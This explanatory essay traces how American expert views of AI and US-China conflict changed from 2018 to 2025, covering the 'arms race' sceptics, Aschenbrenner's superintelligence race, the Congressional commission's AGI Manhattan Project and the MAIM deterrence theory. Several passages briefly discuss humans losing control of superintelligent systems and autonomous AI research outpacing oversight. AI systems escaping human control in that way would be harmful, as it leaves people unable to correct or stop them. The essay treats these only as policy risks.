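# How Expert Views of AI and Great-Power War Changed, 2018 to 2025

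## The case against the "AI arms race", 2018 to 2021

Between 2018 and 2025, American experts changed their views on how artificial intelligence (AI) might lead to conflict between the United States and China. Around 2018, researchers including Jeffrey Ding, Helen Toner and Paul Scharre argued that talk of an "AI arms race" was inaccurate and dangerous. In 2024 and 2025, several prominent texts described a race whose winner could dominate the world, and one of them warned that the race makes sabotage and war more likely.

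Much of the disagreement is about what terms mean. An arms race means two or more rival states raising military spending abnormally fast in response to each other. A security dilemma is broader, and arises when steps one state takes to be safer make its rivals less safe, whether or not any state's military spending jumps. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, has uses across the whole economy. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means AI vastly better than people at nearly all of them.

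### The alarm of 2017 and 2018

The sceptics were responding to existing alarm. In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a plan to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. On 1 November Eric Schmidt, executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, described the plan to a conference in Washington, saying that China would catch up with the United States by 2020, surpass it by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030.

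In the transcript, CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), Schmidt credits those dates to the Chinese government, but they soon circulated as his own forecast. Tucker (2017) missed the distinction the same day in *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt*, a report on the talk for the magazine Defense One. When someone in the audience asked for his own estimate, Schmidt said he expected the American lead to last about five years, after which the two countries would "possibly" be level. He also told a State Department official that Chinese progress did not necessarily amount to an arms race.

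Schmidt and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, both compared the moment to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 shocked the United States into a national space effort. In Breaking Defense's *Our Artificial Intelligence 'Sputnik Moment' Is Now* (2017), Work called for a response from the highest levels of government, including free education for AI students who agreed to serve in a reserve corps. He added that a country that waited for its Sputnik moment would be "too far behind". By the end of the month, Cohen (2017) had cited Work in CNN's *US risks losing artificial intelligence arms race to China and Russia* to say that the Sputnik moment had come.

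The phrase "AI arms race" spread quickly. A Google search for it returned fewer than 300 results before 2016 and more than 50,000 by November 2018, according to Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding (2018), in *Beyond the AI Arms Race*. Search counts are crude evidence, but researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) later searched more than seven million news articles from 2012 to 2020 and found that the articles described AI as a competition more often than as killer robots, an economic gold rush or the end of work. They cautioned in CSET's *Contending Frames* that most coverage of AI may carry no political comment. In their earlier study of three news outlets, CSET's *Mainframes*, the Americans who most often used race language to spur others to act came from the tech sector, the Senate and the Defense Department.

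### Measuring China

*Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, March 2018) gave the most detailed reply on Chinese strength. Ding wrote the report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute from his own translations of Chinese policy texts, and in it he rejected four common beliefs.

Ding pointed out that Chinese AI planning predated the State Council's plan, which many observers had taken as its start. The city of Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month earlier, and much of the plan's machinery dated from a science programme of 2006. He also found that ministries were fighting over who would run AI policy, and that companies, laboratories and local governments were pursuing their own interests, so he did not see the effort as monolithic or top-down. To counter the belief that nobody in China discussed AI safety, he cited a book by researchers at the technology company Tencent that called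 for "strong regulations", though he also found that Chinese institutions took little part in Western discussions of the subject.

Ding tested the remaining belief, that China was winning the AI arms race, by building an AI Potential Index, which estimates a country's share of the world's AI capability on a scale from 0 to 100. He scored each of four drivers of AI development by averaging one or more measurable proxies, then averaged the four scores with equal weight.

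| Driver | What Ding counted | China's share of the world (%) | US share of the world (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production; financing for makers of one type of AI chip | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | AI experts; presentations at a leading AI conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial sector | AI companies; investment in them, 2012 to 2016; start-up funding in 2017 | 25.9 | 41.1 |
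| Index | Average of the four drivers | 17 | 33 |

China scored about half as high as the United States and led only in data. Some people in the industry thought data mattered more than everything else, so Ding asked how much weight it would need for the two countries to score equally. His answer was over four times the weight of each of the other drivers. Solving his equation gives a figure slightly above five.

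The index is less precise than its decimals imply, and Ding called it a first cut. The number of phone users is a poor measure of the quality of the data or who can use it, and the components are weighted equally for convenience. The trend also favoured China. Its start-ups took 11.3% of the world's AI start-up funding in 2016 and 48% in 2017, more than the American share. So the figures are good evidence that China was not ahead in early 2018, but much weaker evidence about where it would be in 2030.

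In June 2019 Ding made his case to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (the US-China Commission), which advises Congress. According to CSET's *China's Current Capabilities, Policies, and Industrial Ecosystem in AI*, he now compared the two countries in three ways: by scientific inputs and outputs, by layer of the industry from foundations to applications, and by branch of AI, such as computer vision or language processing. He concluded that China was not poised to overtake the United States. CSET's *Supporting U.S. Strategic Competitiveness in AI* reports that he gave the United States the advantage in foundational AI and found China comparatively successful at putting AI to business use. Toner, testifying at the same hearing, described AI as a general-purpose technology and recommended immigration reform and work on technical standards.

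In their annual report that November, the commissioners acknowledged China's weakness in chips and talent, according to TechNode (2019), a news site that covers Chinese technology. But they still warned that Chinese uses of AI "could undermine US economic leadership and provide an asymmetrical advantage in warfare".

### Data, oil and the chip fund

The most influential statement of China's advantages in 2018 was *AI Superpowers*, a book by the venture capitalist Kai-Fu Lee, who had run Google's business in China. Lee argued that the hard research behind AI was largely done and that success now depended on applying AI, for which data mattered more than elite scientists. He called China "the Saudi Arabia of data" because it had more internet users than Europe and the United States combined.

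Zwetsloot and colleagues reviewed the book in Foreign Affairs in November 2018 and disputed each step of its argument. They thought deep learning, the method behind the AI boom, had grown out of a long series of small and medium-sized innovations, and that more were still coming, so laboratories doing basic research would keep an edge. They also rejected the comparison of data with oil, because a barrel of oil will run almost any engine, whereas a data set mostly helps with questions about that same data. Records of what Chinese consumers read will help a company predict what they will read next, but will do little for a military trying to shift the balance of power. The reviewers conceded one field to China, facial recognition from street cameras, and found that concerning.

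They were equally doubtful about state planning. Other analysts had cited China's $150 billion semiconductor fund as proof that Beijing could build strategic industries at will, but the fund had invested only $12 billion since 2014. Samsung alone spent nearly $27 billion on its chip business in 2017. Ding had put the fund's target at $138 billion and the money raised by then at just over $20 billion, which suggests that the larger number was always an aspiration. The slow spending shows that an announced sum is weak evidence of capability, though four years of it does not prove that a long programme will fail.

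Zwetsloot and colleagues' last argument in the review was that talk of an arms race could itself do harm. Policymakers who treat AI as a zero-sum contest may field accident-prone weapons too early or unintentionally let dangerous capabilities spread. They still wanted the United States to compete, by funding basic research and stopping illicit technology transfer, but not on the basis of fear and bad information. However, they repeated one of the errors that fed the alarm by quoting the 2020, 2025 and 2030 dates as Schmidt's own warning.

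### Scharre on haste

Scharre, a former Pentagon official at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), had interviewed Schmidt on stage in 2017. His own argument, in Foreign Affairs (2019), did not depend on China being weak. He called China a global powerhouse in AI and its goal of leading the world by 2030 "a real possibility". He argued that the main danger was that countries would rush unsafe systems into use because they believed they were in a race, not that they would fall behind.

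Scharre argued that the AI systems of the time could fail badly outside the conditions they were trained for, that opponents could deceive them, and that testing them often took longer and cost more than testing ordinary military hardware. He gave the example of an AI system that could break into rivals' networks undetected. Whoever deployed such a system first would gain a great deal, so a government that suspected a rival of building one would have reason to cut its own testing short, even if the rival was nowhere near success. Talk of a race could therefore lead governments to act as if they were in one. Scharre wanted officials to tone down such talk, pay for safety research, and open discussions with China and Russia about uses of AI that might cause escalation or loss of control.

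*Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* (Pascal and Hwang, 2019) reached a similar conclusion, recommending a mix of competition and cooperation as better for American interests. Some sceptics still accepted the term "arms race". *The Algorithms of August* (CNAS, 2018) predicted many AI arms races among many countries, on the grounds that AI is more like electricity than a battleship. On that view, the mistake was to picture a race between only two powers.

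Whether the term "arms race" fits depends partly on how it is defined. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) tests the term against a definition that the political scientist Michael Wallace published in 1979. That definition requires abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more states at the same time. The growth must come from their rivalry and not from domestic causes, and the states must have roughly comparable capabilities and closely interdependent foreign and defence policies.

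Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably met the conditions about rivalry, which left the condition about military spending. Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10%, sometimes as high as 20 to 25%. Bloomberg Government had estimated that American defence spending on AI research and development was $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, roughly 0.7% of a defence budget of more than $700 billion. Scharre concluded that this was too little to amount to an arms race.

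Wallace's threshold applies to growth in the whole military budget, while the 0.7% figure is AI's share of it. For AI alone to raise a $700 billion budget by 10%, AI spending would have had to jump from $5 billion to about $75 billion in a single year, which strengthens Scharre's case. However, the test includes no Chinese figure, and a definition based on military budgets misses rivalry funded by private companies. Scharre anticipated the second problem. He wrote that private firms did supply most AI investment, but most of that money was not going into weapons, which made "arms race" an even less accurate description.

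### The security dilemma and the V-22

Scharre preferred the term "security dilemma", which he took from the political scientist Robert Jervis, because it describes the danger even without a surge in spending. Following another scholar, Charles Glaser, he noted that making a rival less secure is not always a mistake, since it may deter an attack. The problem arises when the rival responds and both end up worse off.

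He saw two ways this could happen with AI, one of which was speed. If one military lets machines make decisions faster than people can, its opponents feel pressure to do the same, until neither government can control a battle or easily stop one. Automated trading had already caused sudden crashes in financial markets, but regulators can at least halt trading, while states have no regulator above them.

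The other was haste in fielding new systems. His main example was the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Under pressure to keep to schedule, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic effect called vortex ring state. In April 2000 that effect caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The Defense Department continued the programme despite four crashes during development, which killed 30 people in total.

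The V-22 case shows that a military will skip tests on a machine it badly wants. It shows less about foreign competition, because the pressure came from funding deadlines at home. Scharre inferred that a race would add to pressures that already exist. That is plausible, but he had no example of a military AI system that had failed for this reason.

### What the sceptics granted and what they left out

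These writers all thought AI was important. Scharre expected large gains for countries that adopted it early, as there had been in the industrial revolution. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany but rose by only 7% in Russia. China's share of world manufacturing fell from about a third in 1790 to 6% in 1900. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80% of the world's land. Scharre concedes more with this parallel than he seems to, because falling behind then was a catastrophe. A reader could accept every number and still side with the writers at Harvard's Belfer Center who called the contest over AI a race that the United States "can and must win". The sceptics replied that the gains would come over decades, mostly through civilian use, and that rushed weapons would not secure them.

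That answer holds only if AI continues to behave like electricity, with no single moment that decides the contest. AGI might not behave that way, and the sceptics hardly considered it. Ding mentioned it only in passing, as one of several risks that regulators would face. He wrote that military AI "could provide a decisive strategic advantage", but went on to discuss drones and missiles rather than AGI. Scharre's 2021 argument does not involve AGI, and contributors to a *Policy Roundtable* on AI and international security, including Scharre, looked for the main risks in areas other than superintelligence.

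This was the usual view at the time. A writer for Lawfare (2017), a website on national security law, called AGI or superintelligence "a relatively distant possibility" and turned to nearer-term problems. Schmidt agreed, although his company owned the laboratory he thought most likely to invent general intelligence. When an audience member at the 2017 conference asked him about a future confrontation between countries that each had a superintelligence, he assigned the question to "the movie department" and said that nobody would build such systems in the next few years, according to the CNAS transcript.

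## Aschenbrenner and the US-China Commission: a race to AGI that must be won (2024)

In June 2024, less than seven years after Schmidt treated confrontations between superintelligences as a subject for movies, Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay about one. He had worked at OpenAI on how to control AI systems smarter than the people supervising them. The company dismissed him that spring, by his account after he sent its board a memo about security (Dubach 2026, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of the essay on a personal blog). Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would give the leading state a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to overpower its rivals, perhaps including their nuclear forces. He expected AGI around 2027 and wrote that the United States "must win" the race to build it.

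### From automated scientists to military dominance

Aschenbrenner argued that once AI could do the work of scientists and engineers, a state could run billions of automated researchers day and night. He expected them to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compared this to going from horses and rifles to tank armies in a couple of years, to nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and then to stealth and precision weapons. He also expected robots to take over factory work. The leading state's economy might grow by tens of percent a year, so it could also outproduce its rivals.

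He used the Gulf War of 1991 to show how much such a lead matters. He thought the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in technology. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and its troops had plenty of time to dig in. Attackers normally want three to five times as many soldiers as dug-in defenders, but the coalition barely matched Iraq's numbers. It still won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks.

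Aschenbrenner wrote that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the 20- to 30-year technological lead in the Gulf War. If at least ten years of progress fit into one, as in the first step of his argument, a lead of two or three years equals a lead of 20 or 30. A one-year lead would match that only if progress were even faster.

The coalition's lead, however, was in weapons that were already built and that crews had trained on, while Aschenbrenner describes a lead in research. New weapons must still be tested and produced, and crews trained to use them. The follower faces these delays too, so they do not erase the lead, but they may reduce its military value. If laboratories work ten times faster than before but the weapons reaching military units improve only three times faster, a two-year lead amounts to six years of military progress at the old pace, not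 20. The casualty figures also reflect training, leadership and more than five weeks of bombing before the ground attack, so they overstate the effect of technology alone.

Aschenbrenner's partial answer was that some weapons need little manufacturing. Superhuman hacking might shut down a rival's forces before anyone builds a robot army, and in that case he thought a lead of months could be enough. He conceded that nobody knows "the many frictions that could slow things down", but he doubted they would do so enough to matter.

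Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the Gulf War cannot support his boldest claim, that the leader in AI could probably destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they were launched. He imagined sensors that find the quietest submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones that sabotage missiles on the ground, and factories that turn out thousands of interceptors for every opposing missile. His real-world example of missile defence was Iran's attack on Israel earlier in 2024, when the defenders reportedly stopped 99% of some 300 missiles, all with conventional warheads. At that rate, about three missiles would get through in a nuclear attack of the same size. The leader would therefore need a much more reliable defence, and would have to rely on systems that nobody had ever used in a nuclear war.

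### Could China keep up?

In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought China's models were at best comparable to those of second-tier American laboratories. But he thought the race could still be close, because he saw a clear way for China to catch up: "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms".

Aschenbrenner thought Chinese chips were good enough for China to compete. Huawei's Ascend 910B, made in China on an older 7-nanometre process, cost only two to three times as much as an equivalent Nvidia chip for the same performance. Making the processor accounted for under 5% of the cost of an Nvidia unit, so even expensive manufacturing would add little to the price of a data centre. Electricity would be the harder constraint, and over the previous decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total.

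That left algorithms, which he credited with at least half of AI progress. He guessed that the American lead in algorithms might soon be worth as much as having a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. But he thought security at American laboratories was so poor that China could steal the key methods, or even the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). He rejected the objection that stolen methods are useless without practical know-how, replying that Chinese engineers already knew how to train large models and that the methods they lacked could be explained in a one-hour call.

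Later evidence supports Aschenbrenner more on the size of the gap than on how China would close it. Pentagon officials told Congress in December 2025 that Chinese language and reasoning models had come closer to the leading American ones during 2024 (DefenseScoop, 2025). In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described the performance of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as near the frontier. It attributed much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. Extraction usually means collecting a model's answers and training another model on them. The tighter security that Aschenbrenner wanted would do little to stop this, because it doesn't require a spy in the laboratory.

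Aschenbrenner's confidence in Chinese chips looks less justified. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that China still could not make frontier AI chips at the scale, yield or sophistication it needed. The committee linked that weakness to lagging models and a dependence on foreign cloud computing. The finding suits its members' case for stricter controls, but it also counts against the claim that 7-nanometre chips are enough.

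Aschenbrenner was more careful about Chinese intentions than about Chinese capabilities. He wrote of what would happen "if and when" the Party woke up to AGI, and did not say that an all-out Chinese effort had begun. He recommended assuming such an effort, reasoning that Beijing would notice the same signs of progress as Washington.

### A two-year lead, then a deal

Aschenbrenner thought a treaty was unlikely to hold because "breakout", in which a government signs and then secretly restarts its AI programme, would be too easy. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could cut their nuclear arsenals safely because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. A world without nuclear weapons would be less stable, since a state that secretly built a few could threaten everyone else. He expected AI to resemble the second case. If a few months' lead is decisive,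 a government that breaks out could win everything, and the other signatories know it.

His alternative was for the United States and its allies to build a large lead. With a lead of only two months, he argued, Americans would rush through the most dangerous stage of development for fear of China, while a two-year lead would let them stop for, say, six months to make sure they could control their systems. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China a deal, promising not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence in return for rules on safety and nonproliferation.

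Scharre had feared the same kind of close race, but he wanted to reduce the pressure to rush, whereas Aschenbrenner wanted a lead so large that the pressure would no longer matter. They disagreed mainly about what was at stake. A state can tolerate coming second if the gains build up over decades, but if a single contest decides everything, slowing down without a lead could mean losing for good.

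However, a lead that makes the United States safe in this way leaves China defenceless, which creates a severe security dilemma. Aschenbrenner recognised this danger and wrote that the incentives for first strikes would at first be "tremendous". In his last footnote, he described a limited window in which states would want to disable an enemy's superintelligence clusters before the enemy's lead became permanent. This would be a preventive attack, in which a state strikes now because it expects to be weaker later. He added that his date for AGI coincided with the year by which some analysts thought China would be ready to invade Taiwan, and he saw a real chance that the race would end in the middle of a world war.

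The proposed deal does not remove that incentive. Washington would make its offer only after its victory was clear, but China would have reason to attack earlier, while an attack could still work. China would also have to trust Washington's promise not to interfere, which Washington could break at will, and Aschenbrenner described nothing that would make Washington keep it. In 2025, proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the claim that states will deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, objected to an AI Manhattan Project on related grounds.

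### How the forecasts fared

Aschenbrenner expected the US government to bring the leading AI labs into a national project by 2027 or 2028, with Congress providing trillions of dollars. Dubach compared Aschenbrenner's forecasts and demands with events up to May 2026.

| What Aschenbrenner predicted or wanted | What Dubach found by May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models would improve by spending longer on each problem | OpenAI released such a model within months, and other companies followed |
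| A graduate-level science test, on which Claude 3 Opus scored 60%, would fall within a generation or two of models | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 94.3% |
| Power would limit American data centres more than chips would | The industry came to agree, and turbine makers had sold their order books through 2027 |
| The government would take the laboratories into a national project | The laboratories still competed, and Congress had not provided trillions |
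| The United States would keep the big clusters out of dictatorships | Washington had approved 70,000 advanced Nvidia chips for companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia |
| Export controls would tighten | President Trump had announced that Nvidia could sell H200-class chips to China, with 25% of the revenue going to the government |

Dubach thought that anyone following the chip industry closely could have worked out many of the technical forecasts, and some of the political deadlines had yet to pass. The split between the technical and political forecasts still matters, because Aschenbrenner assumed that fast, visible progress would be enough to make governments mobilise. The progress came, but up to mid-2026 the American government had mostly responded by making deals and allowing more chip sales. His central military claim remains untested, because no state has yet used a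 superintelligence against another.

### The Commission's Manhattan Project

Congress received a similar proposal five months after the essay. The first recommendation in the US-China Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners approved, was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners asked Congress to give the executive branch broad authority and funding for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also asked for a "DX Rating" for items in the AI supply chain, the highest grade in the system that makes suppliers fill the government's defence orders first.

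The recommendation included no budget, no plan for controlling the resulting system, and no equivalent of Aschenbrenner's safety margin or his offer to China. ThePrint reported that Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, suggested easier permits for data centres as one way government and industry could move faster.

Even the goal was unclear. The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in every cognitive domain, then added that such systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second standard is close to superintelligence, and a programme could reach it years after achieving AGI as most people use the term.

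The report's evidence about China concerned technology in general. In the chapter behind the recommendation, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the commissioners warned that whoever led in key technologies would tip the balance of power, and that China's leader, Xi Jinping, recognised the advantages of seizing the "high ground" in innovation. They described the two countries as "neck and neck" across critical technologies, in a passage The Decoder quoted in *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. In AI, though, they thought the United States led in most inputs, including computing power and models, while China was advancing quickly and had found some ways around export controls. That is a reason to worry about the American lead, but it doesn't show whether China was trying to build AGI.

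Helberg went further than the report, telling Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI." The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the report for evidence of this and found none. In 793 pages with 344 endnotes, he counted only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. He also found basic mistakes, such as references to a nonexistent "ChatGPT-3" and a description of OpenAI, a company, as a "closed model". Lovely compared Helberg's claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American hawks warned of a Soviet lead in missiles although the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had dozens.

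Lovely did not claim to know that China was not racing, and his evidence was thin. He relied partly on the State Council's 2017 plan, which predates ChatGPT by five years and is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024. The commissioners had also received classified briefings, so they may have known things they could not publish. But a claim that could justify a national mobilisation needs public evidence, and Helberg gave none. Brookings' later analysis, *China is running multiple AI races*, argues that Chinese developers are racing to make other kinds of progress, partly because of constraints on their industry.

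Two commissioners defended the proposal to Axios in February 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many Americans with a strong reasoning model. Michael Kuiken, who had put the idea to his colleagues, said he had told them to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that China was further ahead than they had thought. Randall Schriver, the vice chair, was more worried about American complacency than about a lack of regulation.

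Kuiken's defence is more careful than Helberg's claim because it treats the programme as insurance and does not depend on knowing what China is doing. But almost no evidence could count against it. By its logic, the United States should race if there are signs of a Chinese programme, and also if there are none, since China might be hiding one. The argument also leaves out the danger Scharre had stressed, that an announced American race could persuade China to start one. When Axios asked about the risk of humans losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks but said he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese, which leaves open whether either government could control it.

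### What became of the proposal

The commissioners were still promoting the idea on Capitol Hill in early 2025, but Axios reported that Congress was mainly occupied with a budget bill. The closest the government came was in November 2025, when Trump signed an order for the Genesis Mission, which used the language of the Manhattan Project. According to Dubach, the mission mobilised the Energy Department's national laboratories to speed up science with AI, a much more modest aim than building AGI before China.

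The Commission's attention had also shifted by the time of its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025). The commissioners proposed renting advanced chips to Chinese users through the cloud instead of selling them, and a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030. They presumed that China was racing to build quantum computers able to break codes, and was probably hiding its best work. This applies Kuiken's reasoning about surprise to another technology, but this time the commissioners said explicitly that they were presuming. They classified a further recommendation on advanced technology, so the public list is incomplete.

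By 2026 the Commission was describing a different kind of contest. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from one of its working groups, repeats the 2024 definition of AGI in a glossary but is mainly about how China uses AI. Chinese companies use open models in factories, collect the resulting data and use it to improve their systems. The paper warns that this advantage may grow even if American controls on chips for training succeed. In June the Commission said that the two countries held fundamentally different theories of how to win leadership in AI. That view is hard to reconcile with Helberg's picture of two states running towards the same goal.

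By August 2026, Kuiken had a new priority, a national data strategy. He told Reuters it was the Commission's most important recommendation, according to *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), an account of the interview by the Chinese news site 观察者网. The concern resembles Kai-Fu Lee's in 2018, but is about factory and robot data instead of consumer records. The objection that Zwetsloot and colleagues raised then still has some force, but the new concern is more relevant to war because robots also have military uses.

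Schriver and Kuiken were chair and vice chair by the time the Commission published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) on 18 November. The technology chapters covered data and the layers of the AI industry, from chips to models. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarises the report and its 30 recommendations. The AI proposals it lists include security reviews of Chinese open-weight models for sensitive uses and a requirement that exporters certify that chip sales to China will not displace American needs. The summary mentions no AGI programme.

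The U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* (2026), a bill from August, would require the government to assess China's advanced AI capabilities, including the chips that Huawei and Cambricon produce, within 180 days and then every year for three years. These reports would show more clearly how far China could get in a race to AGI, but they might not show whether China was trying to win one.

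## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: the race itself as a cause of war (2025)

Aschenbrenner had treated first strikes as one danger of a race the United States had to win. In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) made them its central subject, arguing that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence alone and that any country that tried should expect sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models. Eric Schmidt had expected in 2017 that the American lead would last about five years.

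### Why rivals would sabotage the project

If the United States came close to building superintelligence, it might gain weapons against which China has no defence, or it might lose control of the system and endanger everyone, including China. Either prospect would give Chinese leaders reason to stop the project, and American leaders would have the same reason to stop a Chinese one. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that states would disable a threatening project before it succeeded, and that this prospect would discourage states from attempting one. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being hit first. They thought MAIM already described the position of the leading AI powers.

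They most wanted to deter an "intelligence recursion", which *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defines as fully autonomous AI research and development. Once AI systems design their own successors at machine speed, a lead of a few months could become overwhelming, and people would have little oversight of the result. Hendrycks and Khoja, his colleague at the Center for AI Safety, thought sabotage was feasible because frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are hard to put underground, most laboratories have lax security, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile.

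The escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* runs from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and wider hostilities, which could include threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues thought physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. To keep the arrangement stable, they wanted governments to make the ladder clear to each other, so nobody would mistake a limited attack for the start of a war. They also wanted states to build large data centres far from cities, keep advanced chips away from rogue regimes, and improve their cyber capabilities so they would not need missiles. Inspections would help states tell a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary commercial service.

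For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues rejected the Manhattan Project that the US-China Commission had proposed four months earlier. A huge desert compound would be visible to satellites and exposed to attack, and many of the researchers it needed would be Chinese nationals. Above all, the plan assumed that China would wait quietly while the United States either gained lasting dominance or lost control of the system. Scharre had feared that racing states would field unsafe weapons, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues feared that rivals would attack a racing state before it finished its system.

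### Why a fast shift in power can cause war

Political scientists had studied this danger long before AI. War destroys lives and wealth, so two states that agree on who would probably win should both prefer some peaceful division of what they are disputing. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why such states sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers was that a rising state can promise to treat its rival fairly once it is stronger, but the rival knows that nothing will make it keep the promise. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell argued that bargaining breaks down when power shifts quickly and by a large amount relative to the losses from fighting.

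In a simple example, two states dispute something worth 1 now and 1 again later. A war now would settle both periods. The declining state would win it with probability 0.6 but lose 0.1 from the fighting, so war is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.1 to that state. Under peace, the rising state can offer at most everything now, which is worth 1. Later, the declining state will get only the share its strength can secure, which equals its probability of winning a war at that point.

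| Case | Value of peace | Value of war now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later odds fall to 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 | Peace |
| Later odds fall to 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.1 | War |
| Later odds fall to 0.05, but war costs 0.2 | 1.05 | 1.0 | Peace |
| Later odds fall to 0.5, but the later period is worth 10 | 6.0 | 6.5 | War |

The first two rows are the basic example, in which war becomes the better choice once the later odds drop below 0.1. The example assumes that both states know the odds, that one war permanently settles everything and stops the shift in power, and that the declining state cares only about its average result. It also ignores the losses from a later war and gives both periods equal weight. People who expect superintelligence to bring permanent dominance would reject the equal weighting. In the bottom row, the future counts for ten times as much as the present, and even a mild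 decline can make war worthwhile.

Doubt about whether a state will decline can prevent a war, but only if the stakes are modest. Suppose a state's chance of winning a war may fall from 0.6 to 0.05 or stay at 0.6. If the present and later periods are equally valuable, the state should fight only if it is at least 91% sure of the fall. If the later period is worth ten times as much, a just over 9% chance of the fall is enough to justify fighting.

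Sabotage gives the declining state another option. If sabotage lowers the state's payoff by 0.1 but keeps its later odds at 0.5, the total payoff is 1.4, which is higher than the payoff from war or from waiting while the odds fall to 0.05. This is the strongest argument for MAIM, and it holds only if the sabotage works and the victim does not respond with a war.

Fearon himself later doubted that AGI could weaken a nuclear power so badly. His essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by the research organisation RAND and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He argued that destroying a prepared opponent's nuclear forces would require a huge number of things to go right at once, in an operation nobody could test beforehand. The defender could use decoys, make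 random choices that no computer can predict, and keep its command systems off outside networks. Even a near-perfect missile shield would not stop warheads delivered by other means. A state without AGI would remain too dangerous to invade if it could still destroy a few of the attacker's cities.

If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state's later odds would not fall to 0.05 on anything it considered vital, and war would cost far more than 0.1. He admitted he had no answer to some imagined powers, such as an AGI that could brainwash a country's leaders. But he thought nobody could discuss policy meaningfully while assuming AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow. On that assumption, he wrote, the only rational course would be to try to destroy all such work everywhere, and racing to get the same powers first would make little sense. His case that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI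 is a good reason for governments not to panic, but they might still panic, because leaders act on what they believe. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, wrote in the same collection that the actual pace and effects of AGI matter less for deterrence than what decision-makers expect.

### Seeing a rival's progress

A government can sabotage a project in time only if it knows how far along the project is. Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that reliably monitoring a rival's progress is harder than MAIM assumes. A sudden advance could catch a government off guard, or a false alarm could provoke it. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* lists the difficulty of observing thresholds as one of the first limits of the comparison with nuclear weapons.

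Within days of the strategy's release, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) had warned in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that poor intelligence might lead states to attack too early. Mazarr later restated the point in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writing that intelligence on AI progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

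Hendrycks and Khoja replied that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not governments adopt MAIM. They argued that MAIM would help, because the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. They are right that the uncertainty would exist anyway, but a mistaken estimate does more harm when a government has committed itself to attacking based on such estimates. Inspections would reduce that risk, but rivals would have to agree to them before the dangerous moment.

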